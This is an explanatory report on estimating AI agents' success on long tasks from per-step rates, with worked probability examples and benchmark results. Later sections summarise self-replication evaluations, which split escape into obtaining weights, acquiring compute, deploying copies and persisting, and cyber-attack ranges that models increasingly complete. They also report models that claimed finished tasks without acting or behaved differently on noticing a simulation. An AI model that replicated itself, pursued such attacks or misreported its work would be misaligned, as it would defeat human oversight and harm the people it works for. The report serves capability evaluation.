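# Estimating an AI agent's success rate on a long task from its success rates on the steps

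## What the estimate is and why success rates multiply

An AI agent is a language model that works through tools. It can run a command, open a file or query a database, then choose its next action based on the result. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) uses "model" for the fixed network weights alone and "agent" for the model together with the tools it can use in some environment. Ordinary software, which developers call a scaffold or harness, prompts the model repeatedly and carries out its tool calls. As Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) points out, a test of an agent always tests the model and harness together, so a success rate from one harness need not hold for the same model in another.

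A whole run is one attempt by the agent at a complete workflow. Because model outputs vary, the same agent may succeed in one run and fail in the next. The end-to-end success rate is the probability that a whole run reaches a correct final result. Whether a result is correct depends on the state of the world at the end, not on what the agent reports. In Anthropic's example, an agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

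Evaluators can estimate the probability that an agent completes a workflow directly, by measuring how often whole runs succeed. They can also estimate it indirectly, by dividing the workflow into steps, measuring how often the agent passes each one, and multiplying those rates to get the product estimate. The product estimate relies on an exact rule of probability and on assumptions about the workflow and the measurements that may not hold.

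### Why counting whole runs may not be enough

The share of successes among independent whole runs is an unbiased estimate of the end-to-end success rate, as Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) note in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*. This estimate requires no assumptions about how the agent reaches the result. But long workflows are expensive to run, and complete successes may be scarce.

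Suppose each whole run succeeds with probability P, and let m be the average number of runs up to and including the first success. The first run always takes place, and with probability 1 − P it fails and an average of m more runs are needed. So m = 1 + (1 − P)m, which gives m = 1/P. At a success rate of 1 percent, it takes 100 runs on average to get one success. But a batch of exactly 100 runs has a 37 percent chance of containing no successes, and an evaluator who sees none has little basis for telling a rate of 1 in 100 from a rate of 1 in 10,000.

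Running long tasks repeatedly is expensive. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 17 models on 46 long command-line tasks, such as reproducing a published experiment or repairing a robotics pipeline. An average run lasted 88.9 minutes and used 9.8 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The average cost per task ranged from about $3.60 to $26, depending on the model. Across models, only 3.2 percent of attempts earned full marks, and ten of the 17 models completed no task in full. If an agent had a 3 percent success rate on one such task and each run cost $11, the first success would take about 33 runs and $370 on average, and one success is far too few to estimate the rate precisely. Pilditch and colleagues also note that evaluators can afford relatively few repetitions of long evaluations.

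An evaluator cannot always dismiss a low success rate. Højmark and colleagues have in mind tasks such as cyberattacks, where even a small probability of success may be unacceptable.

Dividing the workflow into steps helps because an agent that rarely completes all of them may still pass each one fairly often. If an agent passes each of ten steps half the time it reaches that step, it completes all ten in about one run in 1,000. But if the evaluator can start the agent at any chosen step, the agent passes that step in about half the trials. Reliability engineers use a related technique, subset simulation, to estimate the probability of rare structural failures. Phuong and colleagues proposed the milestone method in 2024 for tests of dangerous capabilities, and Højmark and colleagues place it in the same family as subset simulation.

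### The chain rule

In this report, a step is a part of the workflow with its own start, end and pass or fail grade. It may contain many tool calls. A milestone is the checkable state that exists once the agent has passed a step.

An agent's data-analysis workflow might have six steps: fetch the data, clean them, fit a statistical model, check the fit, plot the results and write a report. The rates below are invented for illustration. Each is a conditional success rate, the probability of passing the step among full runs that have passed every earlier step.

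| Step | Milestone | Conditional success rate | Runs that get this far, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Fetch | Complete raw data on disk | 0.95 | 950 |
| Clean | Table without duplicates or invalid entries | 0.90 | 855 |
| Fit | Correct estimates from the specified model | 0.60 | 513 |
| Check | Sound diagnosis of the fitted model | 0.80 | 410 |
| Plot | Accurate figure of the results | 0.90 | 369 |
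| Report | Written conclusions that match the results | 0.95 | 351 |

Of 1,000 whole runs, 950 fetch the data correctly. Of those 950, 90 percent also clean them correctly, which leaves 855, and so on down to 351 runs that pass all six steps. The last column also shows why the rates multiply. Each conditional success rate is one entry divided by the entry above it, and the product is

950/1,000 × 855/950 × 513/855 × 410/513 × 369/410 × 351/369.

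Every numerator cancels against the next denominator, and what remains is 351/1,000, or 0.35.

The same cancellation works for any number of steps. By definition, the probability of B given A is the probability that both occur divided by the probability of A. It follows that P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). Applying this once for each step gives the chain rule:

P(all n steps) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 given step 1) × P(step 3 given steps 1 and 2) × … × P(step n given all earlier steps).

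Each factor is conditional on all the earlier steps, not just the previous one. Højmark and colleagues condition each factor only on the preceding milestone, but this is equivalent when the order is fixed, because an agent can then reach a milestone only after reaching all the earlier ones.

The derivation does not require the steps to be independent. The 1,000 runs in the table could come from an agent whose mistakes in cleaning strongly affect its later fitting, and the fractions would still cancel. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, state the rule in terms of the hazard at each step, which is the probability that the agent fails there after passing every earlier step. The probability of passing all the steps is the product of one minus each hazard, an equation they describe as "exact regardless of dependence among step outcomes." The only technical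 exception is a step that no run ever passes. The rates after it are undefined, but the probability of passing every step is zero.

The product can never exceed its smallest factor, so the agent in the example cannot do better than 0.60 overall until it improves at the fit step. The same gain in percentage points also raises the product more at a weak step than at a strong one. Improving the fit step from 0.60 to 0.65 raises the product from 0.35 to 0.38, while improving the fetch step from 0.95 to 1.00 raises it only to 0.37.

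### Conditional rates and isolated rates

The chain rule requires conditional success rates, but evaluators often have only isolated success rates. An isolated success rate is the probability that the agent passes a step when given that step as a separate task. For the fit step, this would mean giving the agent a clean table and asking only for the model.

The isolated rate can be higher or lower than the conditional rate. In a whole run, the agent fits the model to a table it made itself, with column names it chose and a long record of earlier work in its context. The evaluator's table may be tidier, which makes the isolated task easier. But an agent that has just cleaned the data may have noticed peculiarities that an agent seeing the table for the first time would miss. If the isolated rate for fitting were 0.80 instead of the conditional 0.60, the product would be 0.47, and if it were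 0.50, the product would be 0.29. In both cases the end-to-end success rate would still be 0.35, provided that success means passing all six steps.

Lin and colleagues give a small example of how inaccurate such a substitution can be. An agent always carries out two steps, and a single toss of a fair coin decides whether each succeeds. In the first version, both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails. Each step succeeds in half of all runs, so multiplying the overall rates gives 1/4, although the agent passes both steps half the time. In the other version, the first step succeeds on heads and the second on tails. The overall rates and their product are the same, but the agent never passes both steps. Conditional rates give the right answer in both versions. Once the first step has succeeded, the second step is certain to succeed in the first version and certain to fail in the other, so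 the products are 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 and 1/2 × 0 = 0.

If the steps are independent, meaning that success at earlier steps does not change the probability of success at the next, then a step's overall rate across all runs equals its conditional rate, and the evaluator can multiply the overall rates. To multiply isolated rates, which come from trials outside any whole run, the evaluator also needs each trial's starting files, instructions and remaining budget to be equivalent to what the agent would have at that point in a whole run. Otherwise the evaluator has measured a somewhat different task.

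### When the product equals the end-to-end success rate

The chain rule yields the probability of passing all the steps. An evaluator wants the probability of a correct final result, which may be another matter. The relation between the two is:

P(success) = P(all steps passed in order) × P(success given all steps passed in order) + P(success by any other route).

For the product estimate to equal the end-to-end success rate, it is sufficient that three conditions hold:

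1. Every successful whole run passes every step, in the stated order.
2. Every whole run that passes all the steps reaches a correct final result.
3. The measured rates equal the conditional success rates.

The requirement that successful runs follow the stated order removes the last term of the equation. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) explain that this means the milestones are mandatory, the agent skips none of them, and no alternative route exists. In the data-analysis example, an agent might fail the clean step by leaving invalid entries in the table, but still deliver a correct report by fitting the model with a method that handles them. An agent might also discover at the check step that its model was wrong, then go back and fit it again. Lin and colleagues therefore equate success with passing every step only where no later action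 can repair a failed one. When agents reach correct results by routes outside the stated sequence, the product underestimates the task's success rate.

The product is instead too high when an agent can pass every step and still end with a wrong result, because the probability of success given that all steps passed is then below one. This can happen when the steps leave something out. For example, each of the six steps may be graded only on its own output, with no check that the agent fetched data for the right year.

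These two errors can offset each other. Suppose 10 percent of the runs that pass all six steps still end in a wrong conclusion, and 5 percent of all runs succeed by an unlisted route. The end-to-end success rate is then 0.35 × 0.9 + 0.05, or about 0.37, which is close to the product estimate of 0.35 even though neither assumption about the workflow holds. After a change to the agent or the task, the errors could easily stop offsetting each other.

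Even when a workflow's steps always happen in a fixed order, the success rates an evaluator measures may not match the conditional rates. The match matters most when each trial begins from a prepared state, a saved or constructed environment in which the earlier steps are already done. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues assume only that success rates from prepared states are at least as high as the agent's rates in deployment, whatever has happened earlier. They call this the transport assumption. It is enough for their purpose because they need only an upper bound to certify that an agent is unlikely to complete a dangerous task. Estimating the success rate itself requires the rates to match. The researchers stress that the step trials do not test the transport assumption, so it has to be supported by other evidence.

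### Equal rates: a baseline

If every conditional success rate equals p, the chain rule reduces to p^n for n steps. Edward Benson's essay *How to reason about agent performance* (2024) popularized this form of the argument with an imaginary legal assistant that makes each decision correctly 90 percent of the time and so has a 0.59 chance of getting five in a row right. A much higher rate only delays the decline. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, calculate that at p = 0.99 the chance of completing every step correctly falls below one half at 69 steps. For p close to 1, the chance reaches one half at roughly 0.69/(1 − p) steps, so halving the error rate per step about doubles the number of steps an agent can complete half the time.

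The formula also works backwards. To reach an end-to-end success rate R over n steps, an agent needs a rate of R^(1/n) at each. For 90 percent over 100 steps this comes to about 99.9 percent per step. (Benson's essay has 99.98 percent, which is an arithmetical slip.)

When the rates differ between steps, replacing each with their ordinary average overstates the result. The six rates in the data-analysis example average 0.85, and 0.85^6 is 0.38, but their actual product is 0.35. The gap widens as the rates become more uneven. Benson warns that two rates of 0.5 are a terrible substitute for one of 0 and one of 1, because the averages multiply to 0.25 while the actual product is zero.

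Reports of an agent's consistency also raise a success rate to a power, but that rate is for complete attempts at a task, each started from the beginning. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75 percent success rate per trial has a chance of 0.75³, or about 42 percent, of succeeding in all three trials. The product estimate instead multiplies the success rates of successive parts of one attempt, where the agent's early actions affect the conditions it meets later.

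For that reason, p^n is best treated as a baseline for comparison. Wang and colleagues caution that recovery from errors and dependence between steps can both make the true rate differ from it. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law." The difference can be large. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), an agent's mean success rate on segments tested in isolation was 94.9 percent, which implied about 35 percent over 20 segments. The agent actually passed 72.7 percent of the full chains, probably in part because the grader did not recheck every intermediate result.

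## Dividing the workflow into steps

A product estimate is only reliable if the listed steps match what successful runs do. It is therefore safer to derive the steps from runs that succeeded than from an idea of how the work ought to go. An evaluator can proceed as follows:

1. Write down what counts as a correct final result.
2. Collect several whole runs that meet this criterion, by people, by agents or by both.
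3. Find the states that all of these runs pass through.
4. Cut the workflow at those states, after testing each proposed step.

### Starting from successful runs

The success criterion comes before the division into steps because it determines which runs count as successful. *HiSTEVE 1.0* (2026), a study of game-playing agents, tracked 49 hidden milestones across 14 long Minecraft tasks, but reaching milestones never turned a failed run into a success. A criterion can still restrict how the agent completes the task if that matters to the user. Under the rules in the *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), which covers agents that operate phone apps, a run can fail because the agent made a decision about money or private data without consulting the user, even if the task appears complete. Such a criterion makes asking for approval a necessary step.

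Sharma, Mittal and Hu (2026) automate the search for shared states in *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples*. They start from 2 to 10 successful runs, each recorded as a series of screenshots. Their software merges screenshots that show the same state, using a language model for doubtful cases, to form one graph that branches where the runs differ. It then keeps only the states that lie on every path from the start to the final result, which computer scientists call dominators. In their example, an agent opens the code editor VS Code and searches for text. The software drops a loading screen that appears in only some runs and keeps the Start menu, the launch, the main window, the search dialog and the results. Using three successful runs, the method correctly sorted 25 further runs into passes and failures, although all of them came from a single artificial test scenario.

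In the same example, the method can wrongly treat the Start menu as necessary if no recorded run opened VS Code from a desktop shortcut, which bypasses the menu. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) points out that successful examples alone cannot identify the full process that generated them. If a fraction q of successful runs skip a state, the chance that n independent successful runs all pass through it is (1 − q)^n. With q = 0.3, this chance is 34 percent for three runs and 3 percent for ten. If 10 percent of successful runs skip a state, an evaluator needs 29 successful runs to have a 95 percent chance of observing at least one that skips it.

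An agent that rarely completes the workflow cannot supply that many successful runs. People and stronger agents can, but they may use different routes. In an example from *MobileBench-OL* (2026), people often take seven actions to find an app's customer service page because they do not realize that the Help Center also leads there. The shortest route takes four actions. Routes can differ even more when an agent doesn't use the screens at all. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) identifies phone tasks that an agent can complete by typing commands, without going through the screens where a person's milestones would be. It helps to collect runs from several sources, including any successful runs by the agent under test.

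Successful runs have more in common on some tasks than on others. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) analyzed runs by 22 models on 108 tasks that required software tools. For pairs of successful runs on the same task, Lee divided the number of tools that both runs used by the number that either used. Two runs that each use eight tools and share six would score 6/10. The average score exceeded 0.6 on 58 percent of tasks, so successful runs often shared a core of tools but still varied considerably. Lee counts a tool as part of the core if more than half of the successful runs use it, and does not claim that each such tool is necessary. That threshold is too lenient for an estimate that multiplies the steps' success rates, since almost half of the successful runs might not use the tool.

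### Four tests for a proposed step

**Is the step necessary?** A successful run that skips a step shows that the step is unnecessary, but showing that a step is necessary takes an argument from the task itself. In automated planning, *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia, 2011) defines a landmark as a fact that must be true at some point in every valid plan. Suppose block D sits on block C, and the goal is to put C on block A. That C is clear is a landmark, because the rules forbid lifting a covered block. Even with a complete description of the rules, deciding whether a fact is a landmark is PSPACE-complete, which means that no efficient method is known that works in every case. Evaluators of agents usually lack such a description and have to argue from particular dependencies, such as the fact that an agent cannot plot estimates that do not exist.

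The wording of a milestone also affects whether it is necessary. *DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that use websites, defines a milestone as an "inevitable semantic stage" of the goal, such as having completed a flight search and seen the results. This wording does not mention which button the agent pressed, and a search that returns nothing may still count as complete. On the median task, the earliest and latest agents reached the same milestone 36 percentage points of run length apart, so dividing each run at a fixed share of its length would have compared different parts of the work. The researchers acknowledge that such stages may be harder to identify when successful runs are very diverse.

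Treating two achievements as successive steps is justified only if every successful plan must reach them in that order. Hoffmann and colleagues call such an order "necessary", and call an order that is sensible but not compulsory "reasonable". Suppose the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Putting B on C first is reasonable, because an agent that starts by putting A on B must take A off again. It isn't necessary, because that agent can still finish the tower.

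*AndroidLens* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction for phone tasks. An agent must check a schedule before notifying someone of it, but it can filter products by price and by brand in either order. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes only desktop tasks whose parts depend on one another in sequence, averaging 9.2 parts per task. It excludes tasks such as opening a video and then an unrelated document.

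**Can a grader check that the step is complete?** A step needs to leave evidence of its completion. For a task to take a photo, *OS-Themis* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses reaching the camera preview and capturing the photo as milestones. A grader can check each by comparing the screen before and after. "The agent has understood the data" offers no such evidence. Cao and colleagues also prefer evidence that later changes to the page are unlikely to affect.

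The evaluator should also confirm that the step is possible. In *OSWorld-Pro*, some subgoals call for a menu option that does not exist. The researchers kept these to see how agents would react, which makes sense for diagnosis. But if an estimate multiplies the steps' success rates, one impossible step makes it zero, even if agents reach the final result some other way.

**Can the evaluator save and restore the state?** This matters if trials will start from a prepared state, which may include logins, open web pages and records on outside servers as well as files. For each test request, the *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* describes the environment it assumes and marks whether to reset it before every run. Otherwise, two runs of the same request may start from different states and so test different things.

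Some states are impractical to restore, such as the state after a real payment. *ElderBench* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 119 of its 249 phone tasks, including payment and ride-hailing tasks, against recordings of people's runs instead of live apps, to avoid privacy-sensitive operations and unstable outside conditions. If a milestone's only problem is that its state is impractical to restore, an evaluator can still count how many whole runs reach it, or move the cut to a nearby point that is easier to save.

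Suppose the final report in the data-analysis workflow must include both a diagnosis of the fitted model and a figure. The four tests then suggest these changes to its six steps:

| Proposed steps | Problem | Revised step |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch | None | Fetch |
| Clean, fit | Some fitting methods tolerate invalid entries, so a clean table is unnecessary | Produce correct estimates |
| Check, plot | The agent can do these in either order, and may not write its diagnosis down | Save a sound diagnosis and an accurate figure |
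| Report | None | Report |

Merging adjacent steps does not by itself change a correct product. The clean and fit steps had conditional success rates of 0.90 and 0.60, so if no run skips cleaning, the merged step's rate is their product, 0.54. But suppose that of the 950 runs that fetch the data, 513 clean the table and fit the model correctly, and another 57 get correct estimates without cleaning. The merged step's rate is then 570/950, or 0.60. If the later rates stay the same, the product for the whole task rises from 0.35 to 0.39, because it now includes successful runs that the original list of steps excluded.

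### The cost of requiring an optional step

Let P be the end-to-end success rate, and suppose that 30 percent of successful runs skip a step that the evaluator has marked as required. Then only 0.7P of all runs both succeed and pass that step. If passing every step guarantees a correct result, the product, which is the share of runs that pass every step, is at most 0.7P. For an agent that succeeds 40 percent of the time, the estimate cannot exceed 28 percent, however many trials the evaluator runs.

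With two such steps, the product can still reach 0.7P if the same runs skip both, but only 0.4P if different runs skip each one. Measuring this bias for a given agent requires comparing the product with the success rate on whole runs.

### Choosing how finely to divide

Coarse steps leave the agent free to work in its own way, but it may never pass one. *OS-Marathon* (2026) tests agents on long, repetitive office work, such as filling in an insurance form from a set of supporting files. One agent, OpenCUA7B, completed no whole task in either the easier or the harder set, but it filled in 10.2 percent of individual fields correctly in the easier set and 3.1 percent in the harder one. On the *AndroidLens* tasks, which take an average of 26 actions, the best agents completed only 12.7 percent of tasks in full but reached about half of the milestones on average.

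Finer steps also help locate failures. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) criticizes milestone-based phone benchmarks because they show little about what goes wrong between milestones. In the data-analysis example, a low success rate at the merged step would not show whether the agent had damaged the table or chosen the wrong model.

The drawback is that each added milestone fixes more of the route. In the extreme case, every tap on the screen is a step. *SecAgent* (2026) reports that many of the 2,574 recorded phone actions in its test set had valid alternatives. For example, a user can submit a search by pressing the button or by choosing a suggestion. Zhan and colleagues allow for such variation by merging several people's runs into a graph, but each of the agent's actions must still match one that somebody recorded. The best success rate on these recorded tasks was 31 percent, compared with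 76 percent on live phones. They suggest that the matching rule may explain part of the gap, but the two sets contain different tasks, so the rule's effect is unclear.

A list of milestones can exclude many successful runs even if each milestone excludes only a few. If each of 20 milestones independently excludes 2 percent of successful runs, only 0.98^20, or about 67 percent, of successful runs meet all 20.

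A sensible approach is to start with coarse steps and split one only if the agent passes it too rarely to measure, or if the evaluator needs to know why it fails. Suppose an agent passes a step in 2 percent of trials. If every successful attempt goes through some intermediate state, the evaluator can split the step there, and might find that the agent reaches that state in 20 percent of trials and completes the step from there 10 percent of the time. The product is still 2 percent, but successes on each part are common enough to measure. If there is no such state, it is better to leave the step whole and run more trials. The number of steps also affects the statistical uncertainty of the product, and adding steps does not always reduce it.

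For phone and desktop tasks, the labeling instructions in *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) give a rough idea of step size. They call for a small number of meaningful, verifiable milestones at least three actions apart, and a run of five or six actions may have only a final milestone. Following this convention does not guarantee that the milestones are necessary.

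### Handling branches and variable order

Sometimes successful runs follow distinct routes that share few intermediate states. If each run belongs to exactly one route, the evaluator can apply the chain rule to each route and add the results:

P(success) = P(route A) × P(success given route A) + P(route B) × P(success given route B).

Suppose, using invented rates, that the agent on the customer service page chooses the four-action route in 30 percent of runs and the seven-action route in the rest, and that each action has a conditional success rate of 0.95. The agent then succeeds with probability 0.95^4, or about 0.81, on the shorter route and 0.95^7, or about 0.70, on the longer one. Its end-to-end success rate is 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.70, or about 0.73. An evaluator who required the seven-action route would count only the successes on that route and report a rate of about 0.49.

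The shares of 30 and 70 percent are specific to this agent, and a different prompt might change them. To measure them, the evaluator has to start runs from the beginning, but can stop each one once the agent has chosen a route. If an agent tries the Help Center, gives up and succeeds by the longer route, counting the run under both routes would overstate the total success rate. The evaluator can define a separate route for such runs, or treat everything from the fork to the point where the routes rejoin as one step.

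Merging steps is also the simplest fix when the order varies. Three filters can be applied in six orders, and five in 120, so listing each order as a route soon becomes impractical. A single step that the agent passes once all the filters are in place covers every order. Cao and colleagues grade similarly, submitting all the milestones in an unordered group to the grader together.

Whether actions are interchangeable depends on each tool's side effects, so *Optimizing Agentic Workflows using Meta-tools* (2026) relies on experts to decide. Two files can usually be read in either order, but the order of two writes to the same file might matter.

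For repetitive work, a milestone can be the number of items finished. The agents in *OS-Marathon* often chose the next item opportunistically instead of following a fixed order, so "the tenth receipt in the folder is entered" would be a poor milestone. "Ten receipts are entered" works for any agent that handles them one at a time. The remaining receipts may be harder in some runs than in others, so a prepared state should leave a mix of receipts similar to what the agent would have left.

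Milestones can also be defined too flexibly for their success rates to be multiplied. *MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for teams of agents, deliberately defines milestones broadly. In a research task, a team may reach a milestone either by completing five key questions for a proposal or by improving an earlier set. This helps track progress, but if a team can reach a milestone repeatedly and at different stages, we can't clearly identify the runs that have passed all the earlier steps, so we can't measure a conditional success rate.

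### Chains of steps and lists of skills

Evaluators also divide tasks into the skills they require. A list of skills supports different conclusions from a list of steps, though the two may look alike. The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) divides autonomous replication this way, meaning an AI agent's ability to create copies of itself that can spread without human control. It adapts fault tree analysis, an engineering method that traces an outcome back to the events that could produce it, and identifies four required capabilities: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, setting up a copy on new machines, and keeping it running there. The benchmark has 86 tasks in 20 families, based on these capabilities.

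If replication requires all four capabilities, it cannot be more likely than the least likely of them. The AI Security Institute therefore treats failure on a component as evidence that a model probably cannot replicate autonomously. This inference holds only if the component is necessary and the model attempted the task. In the researchers' tests, some models reported finishing tasks without taking any action, and others refused after noticing that the environment was simulated.

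An agent that succeeds on every component may still fail the whole task. Suppose an agent shows each of four abilities in 80 percent of the same set of runs. It could show all four together in 80 percent of the runs, or in as few as 20 percent if no run lacks more than one ability. Testing the components separately does not guarantee even 20 percent, because the agent never has to continue from the state its own earlier work has left. Separate tests also don't show whether the agent would choose the right actions in the right order without being told.

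Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best model in the original study, according to the abstract of *RepliBench*. It had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest variants of 9 of the 20. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and they are not step success rates. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on only 6.7 percent of them has an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

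The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that on 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 scored below 5 percent, and two models scored above 60 percent by summer 2025. The strongest models did best on the early stages, such as obtaining computing power, and struggled more with setting up copies of themselves and keeping them running.

Researchers have since tested the whole sequence in simplified settings. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that in tests by Palisade Research, a security research lab, the success rate of leading models rose from 6 to 81 percent within a year, though the target computers had weak defenses. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports that models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the individual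 steps but made mistakes when combining them. Stronger models completed the whole sequence.

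## Grading each step

To count the runs that pass each step, the evaluator needs a pass or fail grade for every run that reaches that step, rather than a score such as 0.8, which leaves it unclear whether the run passed.

A step should pass if the next step can proceed and a correct final result is still possible. Suppose an agent retrieves 99 percent of the rows in the fetch step of the data-analysis workflow. The step should pass if the missing rows are too few and scattered to affect the estimates, but fail if they include every row for a region that the report has to cover. A step should not fail because of a fault that matters neither to later steps nor to the success criterion, such as an untidy file name.

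A grader that is too lenient distorts the estimate less when the steps are measured in whole runs than when they are measured from prepared states. Suppose that 80 of 100 whole runs fetch usable data, and 72 of those go on to produce a correct report. A grader that passes only those 80 gives 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. A lenient grader also passes 10 runs with unusable data, but those runs fail later, so it gives 0.90 × 0.80, also 0.72. If the evaluator measures the later steps from a prepared state with good data, their rate stays at 0.90 and the product rises to 0.81. Flaws that no grader detects have the same effect. A grader that is too strict lowers the product by either method, because it rejects runs that would have succeeded.

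### Partial credit

Benchmarks of long tasks often give partial credit, because few agents complete them. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) introduces KNOWS, a set of 110 browser tasks that each end in a document, a spreadsheet or a slide deck. For each task, a grading program runs about 25 checks, such as whether a heading is bold or whether the bullet points match the cited source, and groups them into about six checkpoints. The checkpoints are mostly parts of the finished product, such as the title slide, so they do not form a chain of steps.

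Suppose a task has C checkpoints and the agent passes k_j of the S_j checks in checkpoint j. The table gives the benchmark's four metrics. Its example column uses an invented task whose three checkpoints have 4, 4 and 2 checks, of which the agent passes 4, 3 and 0 respectively.

| Metric | Score for one task | Invented example | Best agent's average on KNOWS |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Success rate | 1 if k_j = S_j for every checkpoint, otherwise 0 | 0% | 2.7% |
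| Average successful checkpoints | Number of checkpoints with k_j = S_j, divided by C | 33% | 35.4% |
| Average checkpoint fraction | Mean of k_j/S_j over the checkpoints | 58% | 70.0% |
| Step fraction | Sum of all k_j, divided by the sum of all S_j | 70% | 64.7% |

The best agent was Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, running Claude Opus 4.7. It passed about two-thirds of the checks but completed only three of the 110 tasks, all of them documents. Its checkpoint fraction was higher on spreadsheets than on documents (73.0 against 68.7 percent), as was its step fraction, yet it completed no spreadsheet. One of its slide decks passed 59 percent of the checks, but Gill and colleagues judged it practically unusable. Partial credit can also count one mistake several times. For example, an agent that leaves out an image also fails the checks on the image's position and attribution.

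Weighting makes the score even less like a probability. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) grades attempts to replicate 20 machine-learning papers against 8,316 requirements, arranged in a tree for each paper. A model grades each requirement at the bottom of the tree as pass or fail. Each node above gets the weighted average of the nodes directly below it, and the top node's score is the replication score. If a paper had three equally weighted parts and an attempt scored 0.40, 0.50 and 0.75 on them, its replication score would be 0.55, even though it completed none of the parts.

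*PaperBench* weights each requirement by its importance, not its difficulty. Doubling a weight would change an attempt's score even though the agent did nothing differently. The score also depends on which requirements are included. Some concern whether the code looks correct, others whether it ran, and others whether the results match the paper. Starace and colleagues note that matching results would be enough to define replication, but they include the other requirements so that scores rise gradually as agents improve. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, scored 24.4 percent on the full benchmark and 43.4 percent on a variant that grades only the code, but neither figure is the chance that o1 replicates a paper.

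An average of partial credit sets limits on the success rate, but they are usually wide. Suppose a task has n equally weighted checks, and runs pass an average share F of them. The success rate cannot exceed F, because each successful run contributes 1 to the average and no run contributes less than 0. The success rate must also be at least 1 − n(1 − F), because runs fail n(1 − F) checks on average and every unsuccessful run fails at least one. With 20 checks and an average of 0.90, the success rate could be anything from 0 to 90 percent. At an average of 0.98, it must be at least 60 percent. The lower limit rises above zero only when F exceeds 1 − 1/n, which is 0.95 for 20 checks.

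Partial credit is still useful for showing where an agent falls short. To use the same checks in a product estimate, the evaluator has to decide which ones the next step depends on, pass a run only if it meets all of them, and count the runs that pass.

### Average progress on a 32-step task

Average progress looks more like a step success rate when the steps form a chain. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests agents on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that this Anthropic model completed 22 steps on average and all 32 in 3 of its 10 runs.

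Raising 22/32 to the 32nd power gives about 6 in a million, but the agent finished 30 percent of its runs. The calculation is meaningless because 22/32 is the average share of the 32 steps that a run completed, not the probability of passing a step. A run that fails at step 23 has passed 22 of the 23 steps it attempted, and dividing by 32 counts the nine steps it never reached as failures.

Dividing by the number of steps attempted gives a much better estimate. The agent passed about 220 steps across the ten runs. If it failed exactly one step in each of the seven unfinished runs, it attempted about 227 steps and passed 97 percent of them. Raising 220/227 to the 32nd power gives 0.37, which is close to the observed success rate of 0.30.

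This calculation assumes that every step has the same success rate, and the published totals allow a rough check of that. For an agent to finish 30 percent of its runs, an equal rate p would have to be 0.3^(1/32), or 0.963. A run that stops at its first failure passes step k with probability p^k, so the average number of steps passed would be

p + p² + … + p^32 = p(1 − p^32)/(1 − p) ≈ 18.

The observed average was 22. Chance could explain the gap, since the average of ten runs has a standard error of about 3.7 steps if every step has the same success rate. Uneven rates could also explain it. An agent that always passed every step except the 19th, which it passed 30 percent of the time, would also finish 30 percent of its runs, and it would average 22.2 steps. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing how many runs passed each step.

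Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in April, averaged 16 steps over ten runs and finished none. If its success rate were the same on every step, a model averaging 16 steps would finish about 22 percent of its runs, and all ten runs would fall short only about 9 percent of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence that the later steps were harder for it. Even a full record of progress doesn't show why a model stalled. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that the model may lack the skill for a particular step or may be unable to sustain a long plan.

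Whether an agent fails a step also depends on its budget. AISI stopped each run at 100 million tokens, and Claude Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit. An agent that fails a step under one budget may pass it under a larger one, so the definition of a pass should include the budget.

The results soon improved. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. If every step had the same success rate, raising that rate from 0.963 to 0.984 would double the end-to-end rate from 30 to 60 percent. By the summer, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the full simulation, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

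AISI has since built a harder range, Zero Energy, without deliberately including a route through it. An evaluator therefore has no predetermined list of steps to grade, but can still grade the final result. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, so these are success rates on a somewhat different task from the one it designed.

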